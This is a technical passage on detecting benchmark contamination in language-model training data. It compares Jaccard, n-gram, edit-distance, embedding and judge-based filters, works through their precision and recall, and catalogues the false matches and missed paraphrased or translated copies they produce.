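*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a post-training pipeline that represents each sample by its overlapping runs of seven characters and compares samples by the Jaccard index. The pipeline treats two training samples as duplicates at 0.95, but lowers the threshold to 0.80 if either sample belongs to an evaluation, to catch a broader range of possible contamination. The lower threshold makes sense because a leaked test question can spoil a measurement, whereas a repeated training sample only wastes a little computation.

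One changed character can alter seven of the runs, so a text of 1,000 characters can have about three scattered changes and still meet a threshold of 0.95, or about 15 and still meet 0.80. Lowering the threshold helps much less with short texts. For the train item, the Jaccard index is 0.83 for variant (b), 0.73 for (a) and 0.68 for (c), so a threshold of 0.80 flags only (b), the changed instance, and still misses both near-duplicates.

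Costs also depend on how rare copies are. The test bed of Guha and colleagues was about half copies, so the filter's precision there was 3,080 out of 3,122, or nearly 99%. Real collections contain far fewer. Xin's most reliable policy removed 0.08% of the problems in its sixteen maths collections. If that is the true share of copies, a million texts would contain 800 copies and 999,200 clean texts. With a recall of 99.6% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%, the filter would flag:

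- 800 × 0.996 ≈ 797 copies
- 999,200 × 0.014 ≈ 13,989 clean texts

Its precision would be 797 / 14,786, or about 5%.

This calculation combines error rates from an artificial test bed of maths, science and programming questions with a share of copies from collections of maths problems that a different filter had searched, so the result is an illustration, not a measurement of the OpenThoughts data. The next table repeats the calculation with shares from pretraining corpora, where the mismatch is greater because the texts are whole documents.

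| Source of the assumed share | Copies per million texts | Clean texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, documents with a shared 13-gram | 1,300 | 13,982 | 8% |
| Xin, maths problems removed | 800 | 13,989 | 5% |
| *K2-Horizon*, worst-affected dataset | 260 | 13,996 | 2% |
| *FLUX*, whole corpus | 4 | 14,000 | 0.03% |

The number of clean texts flagged hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the texts are clean in every row. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many copies there are to find.

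A precision of 5% may still be acceptable, although it means losing about 18 clean texts for each copy removed, and 1.4% of the data in total. A developer who can generate new practice questions cheaply might accept that loss, but one with a small collection of expert-written problems probably would not. The 5% is also an average, and precision varies widely between scores. Texts that score close to 1 may nearly all be copies, while those just above the threshold may include only one copy in several hundred. The cost rule applies to each score separately, so it could justify raising the threshold even when the average precision looks acceptable.

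If 800 texts per million are copies, the filter can wrongly flag only about 89 clean texts per million, or roughly one in 11,000, to reach 90% precision. A test bed with 3,000 clean questions is too small to confirm such a low rate. Even if the filter made no mistakes on them, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, and the precision could be as low as 44%. To confirm the lower rate, the developer would need about 34,000 clean questions with no mistakes. Checking a sample of what the filter flags in the real corpus is a much easier way to estimate precision.

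### A calibration procedure

The following steps are adapted from the blind review that Xin carried out on post-training maths problems. They work for any similarity score.

1. **Decide what counts as a copy.** The instructions for the reviewers should say how to label a changed instance, since this choice can affect the result more than anything else. Also fix the precision target and the list of thresholds to be compared, before anyone sees a label.
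2. **Sample pairs by score.** Collect candidate pairs with a first search that is much looser than any threshold under consideration. Divide them into bands by score and draw pairs from every band and every benchmark. A purely random sample would consist almost entirely of low-scoring pairs.
3. **Label them blind.** Two people label each pair without seeing its score, the name of the training collection or each other's answers. A third person settles the disagreements. Pairs that remain uncertain count as errors when checking the precision target.
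4. **Weight the results.** Multiply the share of copies in each band by the number of pairs in that band, because the sample contains too many pairs from the small bands.
5. **Choose on one part and test on another.** Pick the lowest threshold that meets the target on the first part of the labelled pairs, then measure its precision on the second. The two parts should have different benchmark items and, if possible, different training collections. Near-copies of the same text should all go into the same part.

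An invented example shows how the weighting works. Suppose that a first search finds 24,000 pairs and that reviewers label 100 from each band.

| Score | Pairs in the band | Copies among 100 labelled | Estimated copies in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95–1.00 | 400 | 95 | 380 |
| 0.85–0.95 | 600 | 70 | 420 |
| 0.75–0.85 | 3,000 | 20 | 600 |
| 0.65–0.75 | 20,000 | 2 | 400 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the filter flags 4,000 pairs and about 1,400 of them are copies, so its precision is 35%. Without the weights, the developer would count 185 copies among 300 labelled pairs and report 62%. Precision is 80% at a threshold of 0.85 and 95% at 0.95. To reach a target of 90% precision, the developer would have to choose 0.95, which finds only 380 of the estimated 1,800 copies, or 21%.

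In a case like this, two thresholds may work better than one. The developer could automatically remove everything above 0.95 and have people or a language model check the 3,600 pairs between 0.75 and 0.95. If the checks were accurate, this would raise the share of copies found to 78%. Sometimes no threshold meets the target. For example, none of the embedding-similarity thresholds that Xin tried did. In that situation, the developer should report the result instead of lowering the target.

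The recall figures are much less certain than the precision figures. Finding two copies among 100 labelled pairs in the lowest band is consistent with a true share of about 0.2% to 7%, or 50 to 1,400 copies in that band. The share of all copies that score above 0.75 could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 97%. Labelling more pairs from the lowest band narrows this range far more than labelling more pairs near the top. These figures exclude copies that the first search missed.

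The results should be reported separately for each benchmark, because items differ in length and in how often other problems reuse their templates. A pooled precision of 90% could combine 98% on long science questions with 60% on short arithmetic problems. Around 140 labelled pairs are enough to estimate a precision of 90% to within about five points. A benchmark with 30 questions may have fewer flagged pairs than that, in which case the reviewers can label all of them.

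## What false positives look like

Calibration shows a developer how many of a filter's matches are wrong, but not why. A filter can wrongly match a training text to a benchmark item because both follow the same template, quote the same book, or use the same exam format. Raising the threshold removes only some of these matches, so it helps to know which kinds a filter is producing.

The table has one pair for each common kind of false positive. The score is the longer-text score, counted in words after lowercasing and removing punctuation, or in tokens for code. A filter with a threshold of 0.75 flags every pair that scores 0.75 or higher. The last column shows whether a rule that looks for a single shared 13-gram would flag the pair.

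| Kind | Benchmark item | Training text | Score | Shared 13-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instance | A pyramid has 6 vertices and 6 faces. How many edges does it have? | The same question about a polyhedron with 6 vertices and 8 faces | 0.86 | No |
| Negated question | Which form of energy can travel through a vacuum? | Which form of energy cannot travel through vacuum? | 0.78 | No |
| Reversed question | A new man joins ten oarsmen. How heavy is he? | The new man weighs 71 kg. How many oarsmen are there? | 0.60 | Yes |
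| Shared source passage | A 150-word encyclopedia passage with a 10-word question | The passage alone | 0.94 | Yes |
| Stock answer options | Which of these are prime? I. 7 II. 9 III. 11 | Which of these are mammals? I. whales II. sharks III. bats | 0.85 | Yes |
| Common formula or definition | The mass of a carbon atom with 7 neutrons | A definition of the atomic mass unit | 0.58 | No |
| Code signature | `def largest(xs: List[float]) -> float: return max(xs)` | The same line with `smallest` and `min` | 0.89 | No |
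| Very short item | Define osmosis. | Define mitosis. | 0.50 | No |

Some texts are shortened here, but the scores use the full wording. The pairs about polyhedra, energy and carbon come from *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that finds word sequences similar to a query, including ones with substituted, added or missing words. Its developers searched FineWeb-Edu, a pretraining corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, for items from seven benchmarks. The oarsmen pair is also real, and the other four pairs are invented.

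### Changed, negated and reversed questions

The pyramid has 10 edges and the polyhedron has 12, so a model that memorised the training text would get the benchmark item wrong. Edit distance flags nearly all versions with changed details, because the shared template makes up most of the text. A 13-gram rule flags them only if the changes leave a long enough run of words intact. The longest shared run in the pyramid pair is seven words, so the rule misses it. In one MATH benchmark problem, a girl finishes a 248-page novel by reading half as many pages each day as the day before. FineWeb-Edu has a version with 310 pages. The two share a run of 20 words, so both methods flag the pair.

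How many false positives a filter has therefore depends heavily on how one labels changed instances. In the *SoftMatcha 2* search, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark items, and the softer search added 36. The team read all 36 matches and judged that 18 had the same meaning as the item, 11 had the same template with different numbers, and 7 were false. They report a precision of 81%, which counts the 11 changed instances as contamination. If one counts them as mistakes, precision drops to 50%. (Which count is right depends partly on how much such texts raise scores.)

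Even a single team can find it hard to separate changed instances from false matches consistently. The team classed a page about 163/4 as a changed instance of the item "What is 123 / 8?", but classed a worked example with the greatest common divisor of 30 and 56 as a false match for an item that asks for the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55. They may have treated the worked example differently because it was one step in simplifying a fraction.

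Negation changes less of the text but affects the meaning more. Light can travel through a vacuum and sound cannot, so the two energy questions have different answers. The pair scores 0.78 by words and 0.94 by characters, and the team counted it among the 18 matches with the same meaning. The item is too short to contain a 13-gram, but in a longer question both methods would miss the difference. Adding "not" to a 50-word question gives a score of 50/51, or 0.98, and leaves an unchanged run of at least 25 words. "Except", "least" and "false" can have the same effect.

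Reversed questions give the answer and ask for one of the original quantities. AGIEval, a benchmark of exam questions, has an item about a boat with ten oarsmen whose average weight rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces one who weighs 53 kg. It asks for the new man's weight. Orca-Math, a public training set of word problems, has the same story but gives the new man's weight as 71 kg and asks how many oarsmen there are. The two items share a run of 20 words, so a 13-gram rule flags the pair, but edit distance does not because the beginnings and endings differ.

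That match may not be a false positive. The answer to the AGIEval item is 53 + 10 × 1.8 = 71 kg, and the training text states it. Xin's reviewers had a separate label for texts that reveal an item's solution without posing the same problem, and such texts counted as real leaks.

### Text that both sides took from the same source

Reading-comprehension items usually consist of a passage and a question about it. If the passage came from Wikipedia, a web corpus probably contains it, along with pages that quote it. An n-gram rule flags all of these. Whole-text edit distance flags a training text that consists of little more than the passage, but not a long page that quotes it. A filter that looks for the best-matching stretch of text also finds the passage on the long page.

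The best-documented case is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. The paper marked a test item as dirty if it shared a single long n-gram with the pretraining data. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 8,898 of 9,536 items were dirty. Every matching document the team checked contained the source passage but not the questions or answers. The passage is in the prompt anyway, so having seen it before gives a model little advantage.

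False positives of this kind can also distort an estimate of how much contamination helped. GPT-3 scored 36.5 on all of DROP but only 29.5 on the 638 clean items, a gap that could be mistaken for a large benefit from leaked data. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, attributes the gap to the few clean items coming from a slightly different distribution. On SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, the rule marked 94% of items as dirty, but GPT-3 scored similarly on dirty and clean items (69.9 and 68.4).

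*Latxa* (2024), a paper on a Basque language model, reports the same pattern for QNLI, another benchmark with Wikipedia passages. Many items overlapped with the training data even at long n-gram lengths. The team did not count them as contaminated, because the questions and answers did not appear alongside the passages.

Shared passages may also explain two more recent results, although neither source confirms it. The scan described in *QVAC Genesis III* initially found 190 matches with SQuAD in a synthetic pretraining corpus. The developers inspected them and judged them all false, but didn't say why. The scan flagged a document if it overlapped with at least 40% of an item's passage, so text from Wikipedia could have triggered a match. If those 190 were the only false matches, the 17 verified documents would give the scan a precision of 17/207, or 8%.

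The other result concerns BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with Wikipedia passages. *MultiSynt/MT* reports a scan of about 155 million English documents for 32 benchmarks, which found 34,969 matching documents. BoolQ accounted for 23,275, or two thirds. That is about seven documents for each of its 3,270 items, as one would expect if web pages often quote the passages. The index also followed the prompt format of a common evaluation tool, which puts the passage before the question. However, the paper does not report which part of the items matched, so some of the documents could contain the questions too.

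A developer can avoid most of these matches by scoring the passage and question separately, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Another option is to require two parts of the item to appear together. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on pretraining data, removed an MMLU match only if the text contained both the question and one of its answer options.

### Stock phrases, formulas and code

The questions about primes and mammals share only their format. Both have the options "I only", "II only", "I and III only" and "I, II and III". With the letters A to D, the options make 16 words in a row, so the pair shares several 13-grams. The options also make up more than half of each text, which raises the edit-distance score to 0.85. Without the options, the score is 7/11, or 0.64.

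N-gram filters can deal with such phrases by ignoring them. The GPT-3 team ignored any 13-gram that matched more than 10 training documents, because most of those were cultural phrases, legal boilerplate or similar text. *MixtureVitae* describes a filter that uses fixed patterns to delete exam instructions from the benchmark index, and also drops any 13-gram that occurs in a benchmark's own training questions. Some developers in 2024 kept a list of permitted 13-grams, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii".

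If a filter exempts frequent phrases and a dozen websites copy a benchmark question, the question's 13-grams exceed the frequency limit and the filter misses the copies. An edit-distance filter has no list of phrases to ignore, so the closest equivalent is to delete answer options and instructions from both texts before comparing them.

Formulas cause matches when a tokenizer splits them into symbols. Written that way, the quadratic formula has 19 tokens:

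x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

Any two texts that quote the same passage of 13 or more words share a 13-gram, even if one is a history of algebra. Whole-text edit distance is less vulnerable to these false matches because the rest of each text counts against the match. A search for the best-matching stretch ignores the rest of the training text, so it lacks this protection. For example, an item from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, asks for the mass of a carbon atom with 6 protons, 7 neutrons and 6 electrons. A training text defines the atomic mass unit as a twelfth of the mass of a carbon atom with 6 protons, 6 neutrons and 6 electrons. The full texts score 0.58, but the best stretch is three word edits from the item, which gives a score of 1 − 3/17, or 0.82.

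In code, repeated text is often at the top of the file. The Python line `from typing import Any, Dict, List, Optional, Tuple, Union` has 14 tokens if commas count, so a 13-gram rule matches any two files that contain it. Short functions are a bigger problem for edit distance. The functions `largest` and `smallest` differ in 2 of 18 tokens but return opposite results. Filters can skip import lines, but a function's signature (its name, inputs and output type) is part of the benchmark item.

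*daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a stricter rule for Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. When checking data for mid-training, a late part of pretraining, the developers reduced each theorem to its statement, replaced its name with a neutral one and looked for exact matches. They confirmed a token-level match automatically only if the statement had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. The statement that a + b = b + a for natural numbers has about 16 tokens, so a match on it would not have been enough by itself. Exact copies of the raw text counted automatically, as did records showing that a problem came from the benchmark.

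### Very short items

Short texts can easily match by accident, and the unit of comparison matters more for them than for long ones. "Define osmosis." and "Define mitosis." score 0.50 by words but 13/15, or 0.87, by characters, because the two terms share five letters in order. A character threshold of 0.75 would wrongly flag them as copies.

N-grams short enough to catch short benchmark items also produce many false matches. For GPT-3, the team set the n-gram length for each benchmark to the fifth percentile of its item lengths, but never used fewer than 8 words on ordinary tasks because shorter runs produced spurious matches. The *Latxa* team tried a range of lengths and expected many matches at one to five words, because such runs are often common word combinations. They checked the matches by hand for one benchmark, whose questions had a median length of four words, and found no leaked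 answers.

A minimum length prevents these mistakes but misses some real copies. For ordinary maths problems, *daVinci-Prover* required an exact match of the whole problem and at least 12 content tokens. If "content" excludes common words, the train question from the earlier sections has only 11, and this rule would not automatically remove a perfect copy of it.

### Sixteen maths collections checked by hand

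The examples show how each kind of false match arises but not how often. Xin measured the frequency for post-training data, using 16 public collections of maths problems and six benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC 2023 and the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The problems are for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions whose final answers a program can check.

A broad search had already produced 21,796 candidate pairs. Xin sampled 594 of them, spread across collections, benchmarks and similarity scores. In the blind review, the two reviewers chose from six labels:

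- equivalent, meaning the same problem, possibly reworded
- solution exposure
- changed instance
- related but distinct
- unrelated
- uncertain

The reviewers agreed on 531 pairs, or 89%, and a separate pass settled the other 63. Xin used 448 pairs for calibration and held back 146 for a final test. Three of the collections appeared only in the held-back set, and no benchmark question appeared in both sets.

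The study compared eight rules for removing problems. The first used exact matching. The lexical rule added any pair in which at least half of the 13-grams matched or whose estimated Jaccard index was at least 0.7. Five more rules added pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above some threshold. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.) The last rule relied mainly on a language model that had judged many of the candidate pairs individually.

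| Rule | Precision, calibration | Precision, held-out | Recall, held-out | Problems removed | Wrong among sampled removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% | 7% | 82 | none sampled |
| Lexical | 18% | 70% | 30% | 1,021 | 1 of 4 |
| Lexical, or cosine ≥ 0.98 | 21% | 70% | 30% | 1,106 | 1 of 4 |
| Lexical, or cosine ≥ 0.95 | 21% | 82% | 63% | 1,491 | 1 of 5 |
| Lexical, or cosine ≥ 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 88% | 2,720 | 3 of 7 |
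| Lexical, or cosine ≥ 0.85 | 11% | 28% | 97% | 7,701 | 19 of 25 |
| Lexical, or cosine ≥ 0.80 | 5% | 16% | 99% | 16,067 | 52 of 59 |
| Language-model judge | 95% | 98% | 98% | 1,314 | 0 of 6 |

Recall is calculated only over the candidate pairs, which inflates it most for the loosest rule. The search admitted pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the same cut-off that rule uses, so it was almost certain to find nearly all the near-copies among them.

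The last column comes from a second sample of 80 training problems, about five from each collection. A problem can match several benchmark items, so the reviewers checked all 83 candidate pairs involving these problems and counted a removal as wrong only if every match was wrong. At a cosine of 0.80, 52 of the 59 removals (88%) were wrong. The sample was not proportional to the collections' sizes, so this percentage is not an estimate for all 16,067 problems the rule would remove.

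The lexical rule's precision was 18% in calibration and 70% on the held-out data, although the rule and its thresholds were the same. Judging by Xin's weighted figures, two causes contributed about equally. The rule wrongly flagged 5.6% of the pairs that were not leaks in calibration, compared with 1.7% on the held-out data. Real leaks were also rarer in calibration, at about 4% of pairs instead of 11%. Precision measured on only one set of collections would have been a very misleading estimate for the other.

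The judge did much better. The rule removed a pair if it was an exact match or if the model had decided that the two problems were the same or that one included the other. For pairs the model had not judged, the rule required a lexical overlap of at least 0.80, or a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 and the same final answer. However, the precision figures, including the 98%, leave out pairs that the reviewers labelled uncertain. If those count as mistakes, precision falls to 94% on the held-out data and to 81% in calibration, where Xin had set a target of 90% in advance. Only six removals were sampled, and one of them was unresolved, so the true share of wrong removals could be as high as 40%.

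None of the eight rules used edit distance. The lexical ones used n-grams and MinHash, so their precision of 18% and 70% is not direct evidence about a Levenshtein or LCS threshold. Edit distance would probably produce errors for the same reason, though. Xin attributes the errors mainly to recurring templates in competition maths, and edit distance is at least as vulnerable to those. Variant (b) of the train item, with 80 miles instead of 60, shares too few 13-grams to reach the 50% that the lexical rule requires, but an edit-distance filter at 0.75 would flag it and many problems like it.

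### Checking flagged pairs

Removing every flagged text is reasonable when nearly all the matches are real. In collections with many templates, developers can keep a lot of good data by first checking how each flagged text differs from the benchmark item it matched. The following procedure starts with the checks that take the least work.

1. **Trim what the two texts share at the start and the end.** For variant (b), only "6" against "8" remains. If there are several changes, trimming leaves a longer middle section, and stepping back through the edit table lists the individual edits.
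2. **Look at the kind of edit.** Changes to numbers, operators, units, variables or words such as "not" and "except" suggest a different problem. Changes to punctuation, articles or line breaks suggest a copy. The program should convert numbers to one form before this step, so that "two" against "2" does not look like a change.
3. **Look at where the match is.** If the shared text lies entirely in a source passage, a list of options or an import line, the pair is probably not a copy.
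4. **Compare the answers.** If both are reliable and they differ, the problems differ.
5. **Send the remaining pairs to a person or a language model.**

Equal answers are weaker evidence that two items match than different answers are that they do not. The questions about primes and mammals both have the answer "I and III only". The problem that begins "A train travels 90 miles in 3 hours" has the same answer as the original train item, 30 miles per hour, although both numbers were changed. It does not fit Xin's labels neatly, because a changed instance was supposed to have a different answer. Comparing answers is most useful when they are long or unusual, and the Xin rule described above accepted equal answers only when cosine similarity was also very high.

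The reversed problem about the oarsmen needs a different check. Its answer is 10 and the benchmark's is 71, so comparing answers would wrongly label the pair a false positive. A program can catch the reversal by searching the whole training text for the benchmark's answer. Small numbers will turn up by chance, so a hit should only send the pair to the last step.

Comparing answers is less useful in pretraining data, because a web page may have no answer or may put it several paragraphs away. The position of the match matters more there. Answers in model-written training data may be wrong, which can make a real copy look like a changed instance.

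The last step is practical if the earlier ones remove most of the pairs. One person reading all 21,796 of Xin's candidates at a minute each would need about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. A model can do this much faster, but a developer should still have people label a sample of its decisions, including the pairs it cleared.

Some teams automate decisions at only one end of the similarity range. The *daVinci-Prover* team reviewed approximate matches manually and never removed them automatically. *DataComp-LM* notes that a cut-off of 20% token overlap might produce many false positives, while 80% might be too high to catch every contaminated sample. Those percentages do not translate into edit-distance scores, but the same reasoning supports using two thresholds and treating matches between them separately.

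Teams that skip these checks can still describe their counts as upper bounds on the number of leaked test items, as *Beyond Rephrasing* does. Its filter flags a document for a single shared 13-gram.

### What over-removal costs

Every false positive that survives the checks removes some usable training data. In Xin's collections, the loosest rule would remove 16,067 problems, or 0.96% of the total, and the rule with the judge would remove 1,314, or 0.08%. Neither rule would noticeably change each collection's share of the problems.

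However, the lost 1% are the problems most like the benchmarks, so they may be good practice for the skills that the benchmarks test. Removing them could make a model worse at those skills, and its lower score would then look like the result of a successful clean-up. Xin did not train any models, and so did not test whether this happens.

The amount lost also depends on how much text the developer removes for each match. The GPT-3 team at first deleted a whole document after a single shared 13-gram, and found that this penalised long texts such as books. If a Wikipedia article in a benchmark quotes one line from a novel, this rule deletes the novel. They then switched to cutting out the matching words and a 200-character window around them. They discarded any remaining piece shorter than 200 characters, and removed a whole document only if the cuts had split it into more than 10 pieces. The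 *daVinci-Prover* team instead removed the entire example containing a confirmed match, including repeated copies, which is easier to justify when only exact matches count as confirmed.

*MultiSynt/MT* tested removal by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of its English source data, once with the flagged documents and once without them. Neither version was consistently better. The flagged documents were only about 0.02% of the data, so the result suggests that losing that much is harmless. It is weaker evidence about false positives, because the five benchmarks in the comparison did not include BoolQ, the source of most of the matches, and the experiment did not separate wrongly flagged documents from real copies. Measuring the effect of over-removal would require training one model with only the texts that reviewers had cleared removed, training another with an equal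 number of random texts removed, and comparing the two on new problems of the same kind.

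## Copies that edit distance misses

Reviewing flagged pairs can remove false positives but cannot find copies the filter missed. Edit distance counts changed symbols, so it misses a copy if enough of the wording, order or language has changed, even when the problem is the same.

### From near-copy to paraphrase

The table shows the four steps that turn the train item into variant (d), none of which changes the problem or its answer. The score is the longer-text score, measured in words, and "two-hour" counts as two words.

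| Change from the row above | Text | Words kept in order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A train travels 60 miles in 2 hours. What is its average speed in miles per hour? | 17 | 1.00 |
| Four synonyms | A locomotive goes 60 miles in 2 hours. What is its mean velocity in miles per hour? | 13 | 0.76 |
| Number spelled out, unit abbreviated | A locomotive goes 60 miles in two hours. What is its mean velocity in mph? | 9 | 0.53 |
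| Question moved to the front | What is the mean velocity in mph of a locomotive that goes 60 miles in two hours? | 5 | 0.29 |
| Remaining phrases reworded, giving (d) | Find the mean velocity, in mph, of a locomotive that goes 60 miles over a two-hour trip. | 4 | 0.22 |

Each synonym removes one word from the common subsequence, so a copy can have synonyms for up to a quarter of the words and still meet a threshold of 0.75. Writing "mph" for "miles per hour" removes three words. Moving the question to the front shortens the common subsequence considerably, because its words have to appear in the same order in both texts. It can include "60 miles in" and "hours" from the statement, or "what is" from the question, but not both.

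A threshold of 0.22 would catch (d), but it would also catch these two questions:

- "What is the average depth of the Pacific Ocean in miles?" shares five words with the item in order and scores 0.29.
- "A cat sleeps 16 hours a day. What is its average weight in kilograms?" shares seven and scores 0.41.

Both score higher than (d), so no threshold can flag (d) without flagging them too. Comparing characters does not solve this, because unrelated English texts of equal length probably score between 0.4 and 0.5 that way.

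Many real paraphrases fall in the middle of the table. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found the question "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" in the training portion of MATH and "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" in the test portion. Five of the ten words in the longer question match in order, for a score of 0.50. They also print a GSM8K question about a woman who sells duck eggs and a language model's rewording of it. The longer version has 54 words, and 30 of them match in order, for a score of 0.56.

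A threshold of 0.5 would catch both pairs, but in a maths collection it would probably flag far more changed instances than copies.

The first stage of a search can miss paraphrases, just as it can miss lightly edited copies. The two-stage filter in *MeditronFO* would catch the version with four synonyms, which still shares a run of exactly eight words with the item, but would miss the next version, whose longest shared run is four words.

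Few studies have directly measured edit distance on paraphrases. Guha and colleagues ran the closest recent test, but their recall figure also covers the 13-gram rule. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that n-gram matching misses synonyms and calls filters with an added LCS condition promising but not suitable everywhere. An LCS condition helps with scattered synonyms because it can skip over them, but it helps little when sentences are reordered.

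### Reordered options and translations

Swapping the two halves of a text lowers the score to about 0.5, although every word is still there. The longest common subsequence keeps one half and perhaps a few chance matches from the other.

Edit distance is especially likely to miss copies of multiple-choice questions because people often shuffle the options. Suppose a question has 10 words and four options of five words each, and the question and options share no words with one another. Reversing the options leaves only one of them in the common subsequence, so the score is 15/30, or 0.50. Across all 24 possible orders, an average of about 2.4 options stay in sequence, which gives an average score of 0.74. Developers can avoid this drop in score by sorting the options alphabetically in both texts before comparing them, or by scoring the question separately from its options.

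Translation changes nearly every word. A German version of the train item might read:

> Ein Zug fährt in 2 Stunden 60 Meilen. Wie hoch ist seine Durchschnittsgeschwindigkeit in Meilen pro Stunde?

Its common subsequence with the English is "in", "2", "in", so it scores 3/17, or 0.18, which is lower than the question about the Pacific. A Chinese version would share little more than the digits.

This matters more as developers produce training data by machine translation. *MultiSynt/MT* describes about 4.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text that its developers made by translating English web pages into 36 languages. They scanned the English pages for benchmark items but did not remove the matches from the released translations, because they considered the risk low. Searching the translations for English test items would find almost none of the copies. But each translated document keeps the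 identifier of its English source, so a user can find the English pages that contain test items and delete their translations.

### The same program in different symbols

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared edit distance with a structural measure. They searched the pretraining corpora the Pile and the Stack for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python problems. For each solution, they moved a window of the same length through the code files one character at a time and computed the Levenshtein similarity, from 0 to 100, at every position. They then ran Dolos, the tool for detecting copied source code, on the 500 closest matches and kept the higher of the two scores.

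Dolos counts the short sequences of syntax-tree elements that two programs share. This makes it better than edit distance at some comparisons and worse at others:

| Training program | Levenshtein | Dolos |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark solution with other names, returning 1.0 and 0.0 for true and false | 79 | 93 |
| A near-copy with most lines turned into comments | 91 | 0 |

Dolos gives the second program a score of 0 because a parser ignores comments. But comments are part of the text a language model trains on, so the commented-out solution is still a leak.

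Edit distance separates renamed copies from dissimilar programs by only a narrow margin. Riddell and colleagues judged that programs with a Levenshtein score of about 70 were usually no longer similar to the solution, and the renamed copy scored only 79. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) used the Levenshtein part of the method but not Dolos. It found a correct training program scoring above 80 for at most 1.7% of the correct test programs, and concluded that the training set was almost free of contamination. The renamed copy would have fallen just below that cut-off.

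Dolos also produces false matches. One MBPP solution counts the numbers in a list that are at least 0. Dolos gave a perfect score to a training program that counts numbers that are at most 0, but only 73 to one that counts numbers above 0, which is closer to the benchmark task.

Riddell and colleagues counted a score of 100 on either measure as a match and found matches for 3.6% to 20.8% of the solutions, depending on the benchmark and corpus. The developers of the Stack had already removed string matches with both benchmarks. The share could be too high, because some of the perfect scores are false matches. It could also be too low, because the researchers ran Dolos only on programs that ranked in the top 500 by edit distance, and because a problem usually has many correct solutions besides the reference one.

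Rewriting a program in another language changes the grammar as well as the names. Spiesberger and colleagues print an MBPP item that asks for a Python function for the volume of a sphere, and a matching function in C from a pretraining corpus. The two have the formula in common but little else. (The C version is also wrong, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1 when it divides whole numbers. A model could still learn the formula from it.)

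A training text can even reveal a benchmark item's solution while posing a problem that looks different. One MBPP item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The problem in one training text is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 makes the benchmark problem a special case of the training problem. The reference solution uses this substitution, which a string comparison cannot detect.

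### How many copies standard filters miss

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often such copies get past the usual filters. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of MBPP problems and CodeForces programming competition problems. They used an embedding search to select candidates and a language model to judge them. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

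They then ran several published filters and standard baselines on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share of pairs each one would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared 50-character string (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Any shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at a Jaccard index of 0.8, with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
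| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings with a threshold of 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates are low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which may have removed the copies that text matching finds most easily. They also depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. A language model sorted all 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs by form. Spiesberger and colleagues did not test edit distance, so the last column of the next table is an estimate based on the definitions.

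| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP | Could edit distance find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim restatement, with small differences | 15.3% | 2.2% | Usually |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% | If the rewording is light |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% | Rarely |
| Another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% | Almost never |
| Complementary problem, such as keeping the even numbers and removing the odd ones | 1.6% | 4.1% | Sometimes |
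| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% | Sometimes |
| Same algorithm, different problem statement | 63.2% | 42.9% | Almost never |

The largest group in both benchmarks is problems with different statements but the same algorithm. Someone with a narrower definition of a copy, such as Xin's, would probably treat many of these as separate problems. If only the first four forms count, about 312 of the CodeForces pairs are copies. All the standard filters together removed 125 pairs, so even under this definition they found at most 40% of the copies.

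Edit distance is most likely to catch the verbatim restatements. There are about 176 of them among the CodeForces pairs, so at least 51 got past every filter in the test. If edit distance also caught every paraphrase, it would find about 25% of the pairs for CodeForces and 22% for MBPP. A realistic threshold would find fewer, because heavily reworded problems would score too low on similarity.

Even pairs that look easy to catch can have low scores. The judge labelled as "exact" a pair of CodeForces problems in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. The training version rewords the rules, puts them after the input description instead of before it, and includes a long worked solution. A filter would have to separate the prompt from the solution and compare the parts of the problem one by one to have a good chance of flagging this pair.

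### Searching by meaning

Embeddings are the most common way to look for reworded copies, because two texts can have similar embeddings without sharing many words.

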